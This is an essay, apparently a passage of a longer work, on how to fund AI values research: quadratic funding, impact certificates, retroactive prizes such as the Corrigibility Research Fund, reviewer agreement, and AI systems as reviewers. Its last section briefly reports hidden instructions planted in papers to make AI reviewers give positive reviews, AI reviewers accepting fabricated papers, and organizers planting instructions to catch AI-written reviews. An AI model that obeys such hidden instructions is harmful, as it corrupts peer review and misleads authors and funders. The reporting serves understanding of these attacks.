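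In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, one participant describes spending several evenings with his partner deciding how to give away $600 and keeping notes on most of the projects. Another wrote that the wish to encourage people had influenced him more than he expected. That is a decent reason to give, but such a donation doesn't measure the value of the research.

Manifund did not make quadratic funding its main method. In 2026, *Why self-fund your regranting* mentioned it among Manifund's experiments while inviting donors to join the organisation's regranting programme, and called the best way to allocate money to public goods "an unsolved problem".

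### Forty laboratories and a dataset

Of the three test cases, the dataset comes closest to meeting the theory's assumptions, because the research groups that want to use it know roughly what it would be worth to them and the funder can easily check that the groups exist. Suppose forty groups each give $625. The square root of each contribution is 25, so the roots add up to 1,000, and the full rule squares that sum to produce $1 million, enough to pay for the basic survey in fifty countries. The groups would contribute only $25,000 of this, so the funder must be willing to pay the other $975,000.

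Raising half the money might be of little use if the survey needed all fifty countries. The proof assumes that each extra dollar brings less benefit than the one before, which isn't true of a project that is worth little until it is finished. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people make and withdraw pledges until the total reaches the target, so that no group risks paying for a survey that never happens.

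For the proof, quadratic funding could help choose the conjecture. Mathematicians would donate to the conjectures they most wanted settled, and the funder could offer the resulting sum as a prize. Donors would not have to predict who could solve it.

### Should a crowd choose values research?

Defenders of quadratic funding can fairly argue that broad support matters more for values research than for software security. If AI systems will affect everyone, ten philosophers at rich universities have no obvious right to decide which moral problems deserve study. A nurse in Lagos may know of a disagreement between patients' families and doctors that no panel had thought of.

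The rule also weakens the influence of companies, though not completely. If a company gives $1 million to a project that nobody else supports, the gift attracts no match. But if a hundred people have given $1 each to the same project, the company's gift raises the project's full match from $9,900 to $209,900. A company could therefore direct more of the funder's money to a project that already had some public support.

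The donors would not be a fair sample of the people affected either. Gitcoin's donors are mostly people interested in blockchains, and Manifund recruited members of one movement. Suppose a church asks its 10,000 members to give $1 each to a study of why AI systems should respect religious tradition, while ten specialists give $100 each to a study of how to handle moral disagreement. The full match would be almost $100 million for the church's study and $9,000 for the specialists' study. If a pool of $1 million were divided in proportion to those matches, the specialists' study would get about $90.

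A cap on each project's share would help the specialists. Cluster matching might too, if it treated the church members as one group. But members of a small religious minority who all supported the same project could look just as coordinated. To set the correction, the funder has to decide when people who agree are a community with a legitimate common interest and when they are a bloc with too much power, which is close to the question the research is supposed to answer.

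Donors may also pay for conclusions they already hold. A person who thinks an AI should follow the majority has more reason to support a philosopher who has promised to defend that view than one who might refute it. Research that could change their mind might be worth more to them, but they can't know that until they read it. They would also struggle to tell a careful proposal from a merely confident one.

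Even honest and well-informed donors wouldn't fit the theory, because many would give so that AI systems treat other people well rather than to benefit personally. According to Miller and colleagues, this kind of generosity leads the rule to overpay. A cause with many sympathetic supporters could draw money away from one that mattered more to the people directly affected.

Buterin and colleagues also discuss letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If a hundred people gave $1 in favour of a study and sixty gave $1 against it, the sum of the square roots would be 100 − 60 = 40, and the project would receive $1,600 instead of $10,000. People could use this to stop a project they believed was fraudulent, but a majority could use it to suppress moral research that might embarrass them. Manifund was inclined to leave negative contributions out of its own round, partly because they might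 cause drama.

Self-selection is easier to fix. A funder could recruit 1,000 people at random in fifty countries and give each of them $20 to allocate, for $20,000 plus recruiting costs. Because the funder would choose the participants, nobody could enter a hundred times. The participants could choose among questions rather than research proposals. The questions might include whether a medical assistant should tell a patient's family the diagnosis, or when an AI system should refuse an order. Specialists would then decide who was best able to study the winning questions.

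This arrangement would give the public a say without asking it to judge research methods, but whoever wrote the list of questions would have a lot of power. The funder could let anyone add to the list, as Buterin and colleagues envisage for projects. Even then, a new way of framing a moral disagreement might have only five supporters at first. If each gave $20, the full match would be $400, while a familiar question with 500 supporters giving the same amount would receive almost $5 million. The new idea would probably need a grant until enough people had heard of it to support it.

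## Can funders wait and pay once the value of the work is clearer?

A funder can avoid guessing which new ideas will win support by waiting to see which ones do, then paying their authors. This is called retroactive funding. The main argument for it is that people find it easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. Vitalik Buterin and the team behind Optimism, a network that handles Ethereum transactions more cheaply, made this argument in 2021.

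Recognition prizes also reward past work, but retroactive funding is meant to be large and regular enough for researchers to plan around. They have to trust when they start that the payment will come, and someone has to cover their living costs until it does.

### Selling a share of a possible award

Impact certificates are meant to solve the rent problem by letting researchers sell claims on future awards. Suppose a researcher wants to write a paper that has a 20% chance of winning a $50,000 award in two years. The certificate is worth $10,000 on average. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would pay at most $10,000 ÷ 1.1², or about $8,260, today. The researcher receives this money before starting and keeps it even if the paper doesn't win. If the paper wins, the investor collects the $50,000.

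The investor will also want a discount for risk. Suppose she buys twenty such certificates for $8,000 each, or $160,000 in total. On average four will win and bring in $200,000, but there is a 41% chance that three or fewer win and she loses money. With 200 certificates, the chance of a loss falls to about 6% if the projects succeed or fail independently. But all the certificates depend on the same funder, who might run out of money or lose interest. If investors think there is only a 50% chance that the funder will still be paying in two years, even the $8,260 price halves.

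A well-informed investor could improve on a grant committee. If she has worked with the researcher and puts the chance of winning at 40%, she can pay more than other investors and still expect a profit. Unlike someone with a regranting budget, who spends a donor's money, she loses her own if she is wrong. The researcher might sell only half the certificate, for about $4,100, and keep a claim on $25,000. Selling the whole certificate would remove that financial reason to do the work well.

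### Manifund's certificate rounds

In 2023, Manifund built a website for trading certificates. In its review of that year, Manifund rated the programme seven out of ten and said it was working as intended but had not yet found its market. Investors and funders put $45,000 into 34 certificates, an average of about $1,300, while Manifund's ordinary grants came to just over $2 million.

The first round, on forecasting, also earned a seven. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, acted as the final buyer, and 20 projects shared $30,000 between January and October. Every step of the mechanism worked, but Manifund thought the projects were not quite as good as those in Alexander's earlier grants programme. It couldn't tell whether this was because of the certificates, the smaller sums or the narrower subject.

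Manifund rated its attempt to sell certificates in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest two out of ten. Entrants could have sold investors a share of their possible winnings, but most refused. Only five essays got certificates, and none of them won. Manifund's staff had approached the essayists directly, too late to arrange an official partnership. They also doubted whether certificates suited essays, because investors arrived after the authors had done all the work. A certificate sold at that point spreads the risk but pays for no research. Authors who were confident of winning also had less reason to sell, so investors might have doubted the essays whose authors were willing to.

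The review gives several reasons for the slow start. The market needs funders, investors and researchers at the same time, and funders are the hardest to recruit because most donors think about what to support next rather than what finished work to reward. Feedback was slow because projects took a long time and participants posted few updates. Manifund had also hoped that investors would look for good projects and help them along, but this hardly happened, perhaps because the sums were small or because it had not found expert investors. The small sums alone could explain a lot, since the day an expert spends investigating a $1,300 project may be worth more than the profit she could hope to make from it.

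Manifund tried to fix some of these problems in later rounds. It offered about $10,000 a month over three months for community projects around Manifold, a forecasting site, so that investors would learn sooner what the judges liked. It also attached certificates to Alexander's next grants round, in which three funders agreed to act as final buyers so that investors would not depend on one judge's taste. But Alexander planned to pay for his favourite proposals up front, so investors would be choosing among projects that an experienced judge had passed over.

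### Optimism's rewards for software

Optimism has spent far more on retroactive funding, without using certificates. Its first round, in late 2021, divided $1 million among 58 software projects. Its third, which ended in January 2024, gave 501 projects 30 million of Optimism's own digital tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time.

Judging became harder as the rounds grew. In the third round, fewer than 150 voters had more than 600 applications to judge. A voter who spent 15 minutes on each would have needed about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Most could examine only some of the projects, which favored the ones they already knew.

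The voting rule mattered too. If a project receives the average of the amounts that voters propose, one supporter who proposes a huge sum can greatly raise its award. Optimism used the median in the third round, which limits the effect of an extreme vote. But if only the people who vote on a project count towards its median, its supporters can set the amount by being the only voters. Optimism therefore required at least 17 votes per project, which gave projects a reason to campaign for votes.

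In its fourth round, in 2024, Optimism asked voters to choose measures of use, such as the number of users, instead of judging projects one by one. Once voters had weighted the measures, a formula could calculate the awards. This saves voters a lot of reading, but it favours software whose use is easy to count. A developer can also inflate a count of transactions more easily than a judgement of quality.

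The rounds show that a funder can pay hundreds of teams after they have done the work, but not how many would have built the same software anyway. Many already had users, investors or other reasons to build it.

### Max Harms and the Corrigibility Research Fund

A much smaller fund offers retroactive payments for AI alignment research. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 during 2026 for research on corrigible AI systems, which help people oversee, correct and shut them down. About half was to go to ordinary grants and half to prizes for finished work. The donor Peter McCluskey provided money to launch the fund, and Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, manages it as an unpaid volunteer.

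Harms argues that developers should build corrigible AI, which leaves people in control, partly because moral philosophy is too unsettled for them to know what values to give it. In the discussion of *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, a reader objected that a few people might use an obedient AI to seize power. Somebody therefore still has to make a normative decision about whose corrections the AI should accept. Harms replied that research on this danger would qualify for the fund, and that he had already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility.

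Harms awarded $27,000 to six researchers in July, mostly to test the process. At the end of September, he announced another $48,000 in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026). The two rounds rewarded about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. As of early October 2026, he hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

Harms says that the awards represent only his "single perspective", that they were more ad hoc than he would like, and that nobody should take their sizes too seriously. He also explains in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* that he is new to this kind of work. One judge can decide quickly and keep a consistent standard, but a researcher hoping for a prize has to predict what Harms will like.

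He also deliberately passed over some of the most important contributors, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, in favour of people who were not yet established, so he was not paying strictly according to value. This makes sense when money is short, because $10,000 will probably make more difference to a newcomer. But if researchers expect to become ineligible once they are famous, investors should pay less for a claim on work whose value takes ten years to become clear.

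### Expecting the next award

The September awards also included work from before the fund existed. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a 2025 paper on changing an AI system's goals so that it accepts later corrections. Because the paper came first, the prize can only affect what Hudson and others do next, and only if they expect more prizes.

Suppose a month of work on corrigibility would give a researcher a 20% chance of winning $10,000. The expected value is $2,000 if the fund is certain to continue and $1,000 if it has a 50% chance of continuing. Neither sum would pay for a month of work, though either might persuade a salaried researcher to choose corrigibility over another topic. As with vaccines, researchers will rely on a promise only if the funder is bound by it or has a record of keeping such promises.

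Harms is trying to build such a record. He wants the prizes to become "regular, predictable, and large", and the fund's rules let good work win more than once, including in later years. If the fund continues into 2027, he intends to reserve some money for work from earlier years. But the announcement says the fund's long-term existence is not guaranteed. It also encourages researchers to make deals with investors, modeled on impact certificates. An investor who made such a deal would be betting on both Harms's future opinions and the fund's survival.

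The fund's ordinary grants show who might be left out if it offered only prizes. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports over 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million in total. Harms could fund eight of them, for a total of $132,000. An undergraduate received $3,000, and a physician received $1,500 for a pilot study of AI systems that override people's decisions for their own good. Neither had a body of published safety research to reward. Hudson, who had already received money for finished work, was granted $20,000 for his new research group. Harms hopes that others will start with a grant and win prizes once their work has proved good.

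He also tries not to waste applicants' time. A prize requires no application, and he says that anyone who needs more than a few hours for a grant application is probably doing something wrong. Without applications, he has to find the work himself. By the time he made the July awards, he had received only seven emails about the fund, three of them about prizes. Under Delaney's post on prizes, a commenter apparently from Manifund argued that enthusiasts underestimate this part of the job, which includes chasing possible entrants and giving quick feedback, and that it often matters more than a big pot of money.

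### Ten juries for each year of work

Delaney's post also prompted a design for retroactive funding on a much larger scale, the "Rolling Hindsight prize", which would go to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year. The idea is presumably a reader's, because it appears among the replies below the post and not in the version that Delaney put on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Juries would judge the work done in each of ten years, starting with 2027. They would judge each year's work annually for the following ten years, so work done in 2027 would go before a jury every year from 2028 to 2037. Each jury would award $10 million for each year of work it judged, and could divide the money among several projects. Each of the ten years of work would receive ten awards, making 100 awards and a total of $1 billion.

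The payments would start small, with one award in 2028 for work done in 2027. They would peak in 2037 with ten awards, one for each year of work, together costing $100 million. The number of awards would then fall until the last one in 2046. The $1 billion total assumes that the money earns nothing before it is paid out. If the fund earned 10% a year from the start, it would need only about $380 million to make every payment.

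This design can reward work that a single verdict might miss. If a researcher warns in 2028 about a fault that nobody observes in an AI system until 2034, the early juries would probably ignore the warning, but later ones could still reward it. Each jury would also control only a tenth of the money for each year, which limits the influence of a jury with odd tastes.

For researchers, the reward would be substantial but hard to predict. If 1,000 serious projects a year had equal chances, each would have a claim worth $100,000 on average, or about $61,000 after discounting the ten payments at 10% a year. An investor might well advance a few months' salary against that claim. But the chances would be far from equal, because philosophers would compete with engineers, officials and anyone else who had helped things go well. The reader who proposed the prize thought everything depended on picking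 the juries and getting them to say what they would count as success. Jurors who were famous or had published their views might help researchers guess what would be rewarded. A jury for 2046 could hardly be named today, though, and its members might not feel bound by what others had written.

### Who gains when the money waits?

Delaney thinks a donor with fast-growing investments could easily more than double the money by paying later. Suppose a donor has $100,000 in shares that grow by 40% a year. After two years she can award $196,000. A researcher who could earn only 10% a year on savings would value that $196,000 at $162,000 today, so both would gain from the delay.

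As a reader pointed out, the gain disappears if the funder and the researcher can both earn 40% a year, because the $196,000 is then worth $100,000 to the researcher today. If the researcher has no savings and would have to borrow at 60% a year to pay rent, the same payment is worth only about $77,000.

The objection also applies to certificates. An investor who can buy the same fast-growing shares will demand 40% a year from a certificate too, so they will pay only $100,000 for a guaranteed award of $196,000. Delay creates a real gain only when the donor has an investment that the investor can't buy. An employee with shares in a private AI company may have one, and Delaney has such donors in mind.

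Fast-growing shares can also collapse. Delaney says the prize money should sit with a reputable body that is very unlikely to go bankrupt, but even a solvent fund's shares can halve in value. The fund could promise a fixed sum and keep enough safe assets to pay it, but then it would give up much of the growth that justified the delay. Waiting is also a problem if the research is urgent. A researcher who takes another job because the award is four years away won't produce an answer in time for the systems that companies build next year.

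### What hindsight shows about the values question

Waiting helps with the dataset, because its value depends on use. After five years, a funder could ask which developers had used it and whether it had changed what they did. Suppose the survey costs $1 million and investors see a 50% chance that it will prove useful enough for an award. To recover their money with a return of 10% a year, they would need the promise of about $3.2 million. The funder would have a 50% chance of paying that amount, five years later. If the funder also earns 10% a year, the expected cost in today's money is $1 million, the same as paying for the survey now. Investors would also demand an extra return for risk, which the funder would pay in exchange for not having to pay for a useless dataset.

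Waiting helps less with the values question. Suppose that in 2027 a philosopher argues that an AI medical assistant should follow local custom when deciding whether to tell a patient's family the diagnosis first. By 2032 three companies have adopted the rule and complaints have fallen. A jury can see that companies used the work. But complaints may have fallen because some patients never learned that their families knew about the illness before they did. Even if the jury discovered this, its members could disagree about whether those patients had been wronged.

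Funders who wait can still test the factual claims in a moral argument. If the philosopher had predicted that patients would trust the assistant more, researchers could ask patients whether they did. If a critic had predicted that families would use the information to pressure patients into refusing treatment, hospital records might show whether that happened. Several years of criticism would also expose contradictions that judges had missed. A funder could reasonably reward a philosopher whose predictions held up and whose reasoning survived the criticism, even without agreeing with the conclusion.

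Waiting can show funders which work was influential, but they may still disagree about whether its influence was good. By 1800 a jury would have seen easily that Rousseau's essay on inequality had mattered more than the abbé Talbert's winning entry. The French revolutionaries admired Rousseau so much that they moved his remains to the Panthéon in Paris, while Edmund Burke thought his ideas had corrupted their morals. Jurors from the two camps would have agreed that he was influential but argued bitterly about whether to reward it. Rousseau had also been dead for more than twenty years, so only his heirs or an investor could have collected the money.

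With AI, the winning answer could also shape the people who later judge it. If most assistants followed local custom for ten years, many jurors would have grown used to it, and a rule that seemed intrusive in 2027 might seem like good manners in 2037. The rolling prize's repeated verdicts would help a little. If the 2028 jury, which had little experience of the rule, and the 2037 jury both favoured the same argument, familiarity alone could not explain their agreement. If only the later jury favoured it, the funder would not know whether people had learned something or had just got used to the rule.

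## How can a funder judge results that nobody can verify?

A funder who cannot tell whether an argument is right can make the work worse by rewarding something countable instead. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why. In its model, an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the employer offers a bonus for those tasks, the worker tries harder at them but gives less attention to the rest.

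Their main example is teaching. If schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers have reason to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some may even cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

### When a fixed salary beats a bonus

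Suppose a philosopher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and to divide the hours as the funder asks. The funder wants 30 hours of thinking and 10 of writing papers. It can count papers but can't measure thinking, so it adds a bonus of $500 per paper. Moving an hour from thinking to writing now earns the philosopher more money and is no more tiring. In the model, the philosopher spends all 40 hours writing and produces worthless papers. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus, even if the funder can measure the other task well.

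This result is extreme because the model treats the hours as interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that a bonus is more useful when doing one task makes the other easier. That may be partly true here, since writing an argument down is a good way to find its flaws. But when tasks compete for time, the harder one task is to measure, the smaller the bonus for the other should be.

Citations are an obvious measure of research on values, but paying for them would reward philosophers for writing survey articles or defending shocking views that colleagues feel obliged to refute. Paying for scores on a moral-judgement test would be worse. If a funder paid teams according to how often their AI system agreed with most survey respondents on 1,000 dilemmas, a team could raise its score from 70% to 95% by training the system on similar dilemmas, without improving how it treats a patient whose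 case resembles none of them. The team would also have no reason to ask whether the majority was right, because the majority's answer is correct by definition on this test.

One partial remedy, based on the model, is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. A funder could pay a survey firm for each completed interview and pay a salary to the philosopher who works out what the answers imply. But the funder would still need the opinions of people who understand the work to decide whose salary to renew.

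### How often do expert reviewers agree?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the National Institutes of Health's review process and studied how 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

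However, all 25 applications were good ones that eventually won funding. Reviewers who can easily tell a strong application from a weak one may still disagree about which of two strong ones is better. Statisticians measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than the reviewers. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee estimated the reliability of a single review at about 0.4 among 72 applications to a biomedical programme. When they looked only at the best applications, some estimates fell to zero.

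Even over the full range, agreement is low. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied reviews for four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews increases reliability because reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For the Norwegian Research Council, where *r* was 0.23, three reviewers would give 0.47, and it would take eleven to pass 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. In a round with 800 applications, as in the Alignment Project, eleven reviews of two hours each would take 17,600 hours, or about ten working years.

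Replacing harsh or lenient reviewers would do little good, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists disagreed somewhat more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to disagree about. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites an earlier comparison that found similar reliability in the humanities and social sciences (0.21) and in the sciences (0.19).

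Journal reviewers do only slightly better, although they see finished work. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34. Hiding the authors' names made no detectable difference, but only three of the 44 results in that analysis came from journals known to hide them. Agreement didn't vary detectably by discipline either, though the comparison didn't include philosophy.

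Reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Agreement on the top-scoring applications was lower partly because the fundable range was narrow, so a small difference in scores could push a strong application out of it. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues recommend a partial lottery, much as Gross and Bergstrom do.

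Liv Langfeldt, a researcher quoted by Bornmann and colleagues, argues that low agreement may mean that a panel represents many views of what good research is. For the values question, full agreement would be a bad sign. A funder could raise agreement by hiring five former students of the same professor, but it would learn less from them.

### Why panels struggled with philosophy

The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of American panels that award fellowships across the humanities and social sciences. In an interview quoted in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009), she called philosophy "a problem discipline". Philosophers thought that other people were not qualified to judge their work. They also saw dispute as the point of the discipline, so they didn't agree on which proposals were good. Panellists from other fields often thought the philosophers' comments showed a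 misplaced sense of superiority and discounted them.

*Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher* (Lamont, 2009) adds that programme officers had to remind panellists to "be kind" to philosophy. Panellists singled out philosophers for failing to explain why their research mattered. Historians won the most awards, partly because they wrote well and agreed on what good craftsmanship looked like. They could recognize careful use of an archive even if they disagreed about the causes of the French Revolution.

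Lamont acknowledged that the mix of people on the panels may explain some of this. Many philosophers in English-speaking universities work more closely with psychologists, linguists and lawyers than with literary scholars, and might have fared better with those colleagues as judges. In values research for AI, engineers would judge philosophers, and they may be just as impatient. A funder could ask philosophers whether an argument holds together and ask engineers or nurses whether they could use it. Neither group would then have to defer to the other on its own subject.

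### Criteria, blind readers and crowds

With published criteria, judges at least know what to look for. FQxI, an institute that supports research on foundational questions in physics, combines such criteria with several rounds of reading. In its 2025 essay contest, authors remained anonymous until the results were announced. At least two expert readers scored each eligible essay from 1 to 10, and the institute's members and the other entrants could score it too. A separate panel then chose the winners from the finalists. According to FQxI's *How Quantum is Life?*, the panel was to look for relevant, interesting, rigorously argued and accessible essays.

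Using many readers reduces each one's influence on the score, but entrants who rate essays have a reason to mark down their rivals. FQxI uses the expert readers partly to guard against rating fraud. It also requires entrants to rate three assigned essays to be eligible as finalists, so that less popular essays get some readers.

The institute's criteria don't include whether the conclusion is true. Neither do those of the Berggruen essay prize, which for 2026 are originality, clarity and style, according to Fundit's *Berggruen Prize Essay Competition*. Leaving truth out is sensible when nobody can check the answer, but reviewers can still disagree when the criteria are precise. When journals in the *Structured peer review* trial asked reviewers the same questions about 107 manuscripts, reviewers agreed 72% of the time about flow and structure, but only 53% of the time about whether the results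 supported the conclusions.

### Two essays at a time

Judges can compare essays in pairs instead of scoring them. This removes one cause of disagreement, because a harsh judge and a generous one may rank two essays identically while giving them very different scores. A statistical model turns the judges' choices into a ranking. If judges prefer essay A to essay B three times out of four, the model gives A three times B's strength. If they prefer B to C two times out of three, B gets twice C's strength, so A has six times C's. The model then predicts that judges would prefer A to C six times out of seven, even if nobody has compared the two.

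Verhavert and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of 49 exercises, mostly in education, in which judges compared pieces of work in pairs. They found that 10 to 14 comparisons per piece were enough for a reliability of 0.7. At 12 comparisons per essay, the AI Impacts contest's ninety essays would have needed 540 comparisons, or 27 for each of twenty judges, which is a lot of reading for volunteers.

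The method can also hide disagreements about values. Suppose one judge ranks three essays A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model would rate the essays as equally good, even though the judges want different things. A funder should look at each judge's choices before trusting the combined ranking.

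### Paying for a changed mind

A sponsor can also publish its beliefs and pay for arguments that change them. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, published its probabilities for several claims about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for work that moved them far enough. The exchange collapsed two months later, before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy's Worldviews Contest followed in 2023, but its entries barely changed the judges' minds.

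This approach doesn't require an agreed answer, but the sponsor must report honestly what they now think. The sponsor saves money by claiming to be unmoved, so it would be better to use readers who don't pay the prize. Suppose twenty readers are on average 70% confident that a medical assistant should follow local custom about telling a patient's family the diagnosis. After they read an essay against this, their average falls to 55%. At $1,000 per percentage point, the author earns $15,000. A second essay then answers the first and moves the average back to 70%, earning its author another $15,000.

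The funder has now paid $30,000, and its readers hold the same views they began with. They may understand the question much better, or they may just believe whichever essay they read last. Asking them again a month after they had read both essays would reduce the effect of reading order. But the funder would still be rewarding persuasion, and a persuasive argument can be wrong.

### Letting rivals design the test

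In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and settle beforehand what would count against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to hostile replies in journals. The method helps a funder because neither side can later dismiss the test as one its opponents invented.

The Cogitate Consortium published the best-known recent example, a comparison of two theories of consciousness, in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when information about it spreads widely through the brain, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system affect one another, and its most likely location is the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed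 on the predictions, and researchers who were committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for up to 1.5 seconds.

Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, and that was mostly missing too. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct. Neither theory's supporters abandoned it, since they could blame the measurements or a secondary assumption, but other scientists now know which predictions failed.

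The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that one group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the other gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer, but they expected one of the best to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

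Those people disagreed about a prediction, which will eventually prove true or false. Two philosophers who disagree about the medical assistant could agree to ask patients, a year later, whether they were glad that their families had heard first. The defender of local custom might concede that it would be a serious problem if 30% of patients objected, while the critic might think 1% was too many. The survey could show which of them had misjudged patients' reactions, but not how many objections would be too many. The funder would still have learned that they disagreed about the threshold, which the philosophers themselves may not have known when they started.

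### The Bayesian truth serum

All these methods depend on judges saying what they think. A junior philosopher might praise a famous professor's weak argument, or vote with the expected majority to seem sensible. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest opinions when nobody can check them.

Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The funder pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a large group say that an argument succeeds, but the average prediction (Prelec uses a geometric average) was 25%. Each of them earns an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If the other 60% say it fails, and the average prediction for that answer was 75%, they each score ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

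Honest answers have a higher expected score because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose it is common knowledge that either 60% or 20% of philosophers will accept an argument, with equal probability. A philosopher who finds it convincing should think the 60% figure more likely and expect 50% to accept it, while one who finds it unconvincing should expect 33%. Those who accept the argument therefore expect their answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. If everyone else is honest, one of them can expect an information score of about 0.11 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying. The same reasoning holds for people who know that they are in the minority.

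The guarantee holds only if the group is large, its members start from similar expectations, and each believes that the others are answering honestly. It therefore offers little protection on a panel of five colleagues, who can also agree on their answers in advance. But the method can be useful in practice. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices and promised some of them larger donations to charity if their answers scored as more truthful under the truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

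An honest opinion can still be mistaken. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. The truth serum would have rewarded honest doctors in both surveys, but it could not have shown which group was right.

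Prelec later helped develop a related method that is designed to find true answers. It picks the answer that proves more popular than people predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others make this mistake, so they predict that they will be outnumbered. Harrisburg then turns out to be more popular than predicted. This works when the minority knows something that the majority doesn't. In ethics, a perceptive minority and a deluded sect may both expect to be outnumbered, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

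### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could make it affordable to get eleven reviews of every application. At its 2026 conference the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, gave every paper in the main track one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The organizers reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in less than a day. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research.

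AI reviewers can also agree with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. A team at Stanford tested its Agentic Reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, in 2025. The correlation between the system's scores and a human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. The team had calibrated the system on other papers from the same conference, which presumably helped. Matching human reviewers is also not much of an achievement, given how little they agree.

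Ten more reviews from the same model would also add less information than ten from different people. The formula for averaging reviews assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If a model overrates confident prose, it will probably do so in all eleven reviews, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

Language models make some of the same mistakes as human reviewers. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, had a language model evaluate economics papers 27,090 times while they varied the supposed authors. The model could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but it rated papers higher when they were attributed to famous economists, prominent institutions or men. A funder can remove the names, but it may be harder to correct for the model's difficulty in distinguishing the best genuine papers from good imitations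 written by AI.

Authors have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions, some in white text, telling AI systems to give a positive review. Software can remove hidden text, but not misleading arguments. For *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had an AI system write convincing-looking papers with invented results. AI reviewers often scored these papers high enough for acceptance, sometimes after detecting signs that something was wrong.

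Funders who prefer human reviewers may be getting AI reviews anyway. In 2026 the organizers of ICML, another AI conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers so that a chatbot's review would contain telltale phrases. They then rejected about 500 papers connected with reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to.

A language model used to judge moral arguments may also be biased by its training. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several language models moral dilemmas and found that most were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could change when a question was reworded from whether to do something to whether to avoid doing it. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced these biases mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models may do better, but a company's training will still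 shape which moral arguments its model favours. If a funder uses that model to choose among theories of what AI systems should value, the company's earlier choices will partly determine which theory wins.

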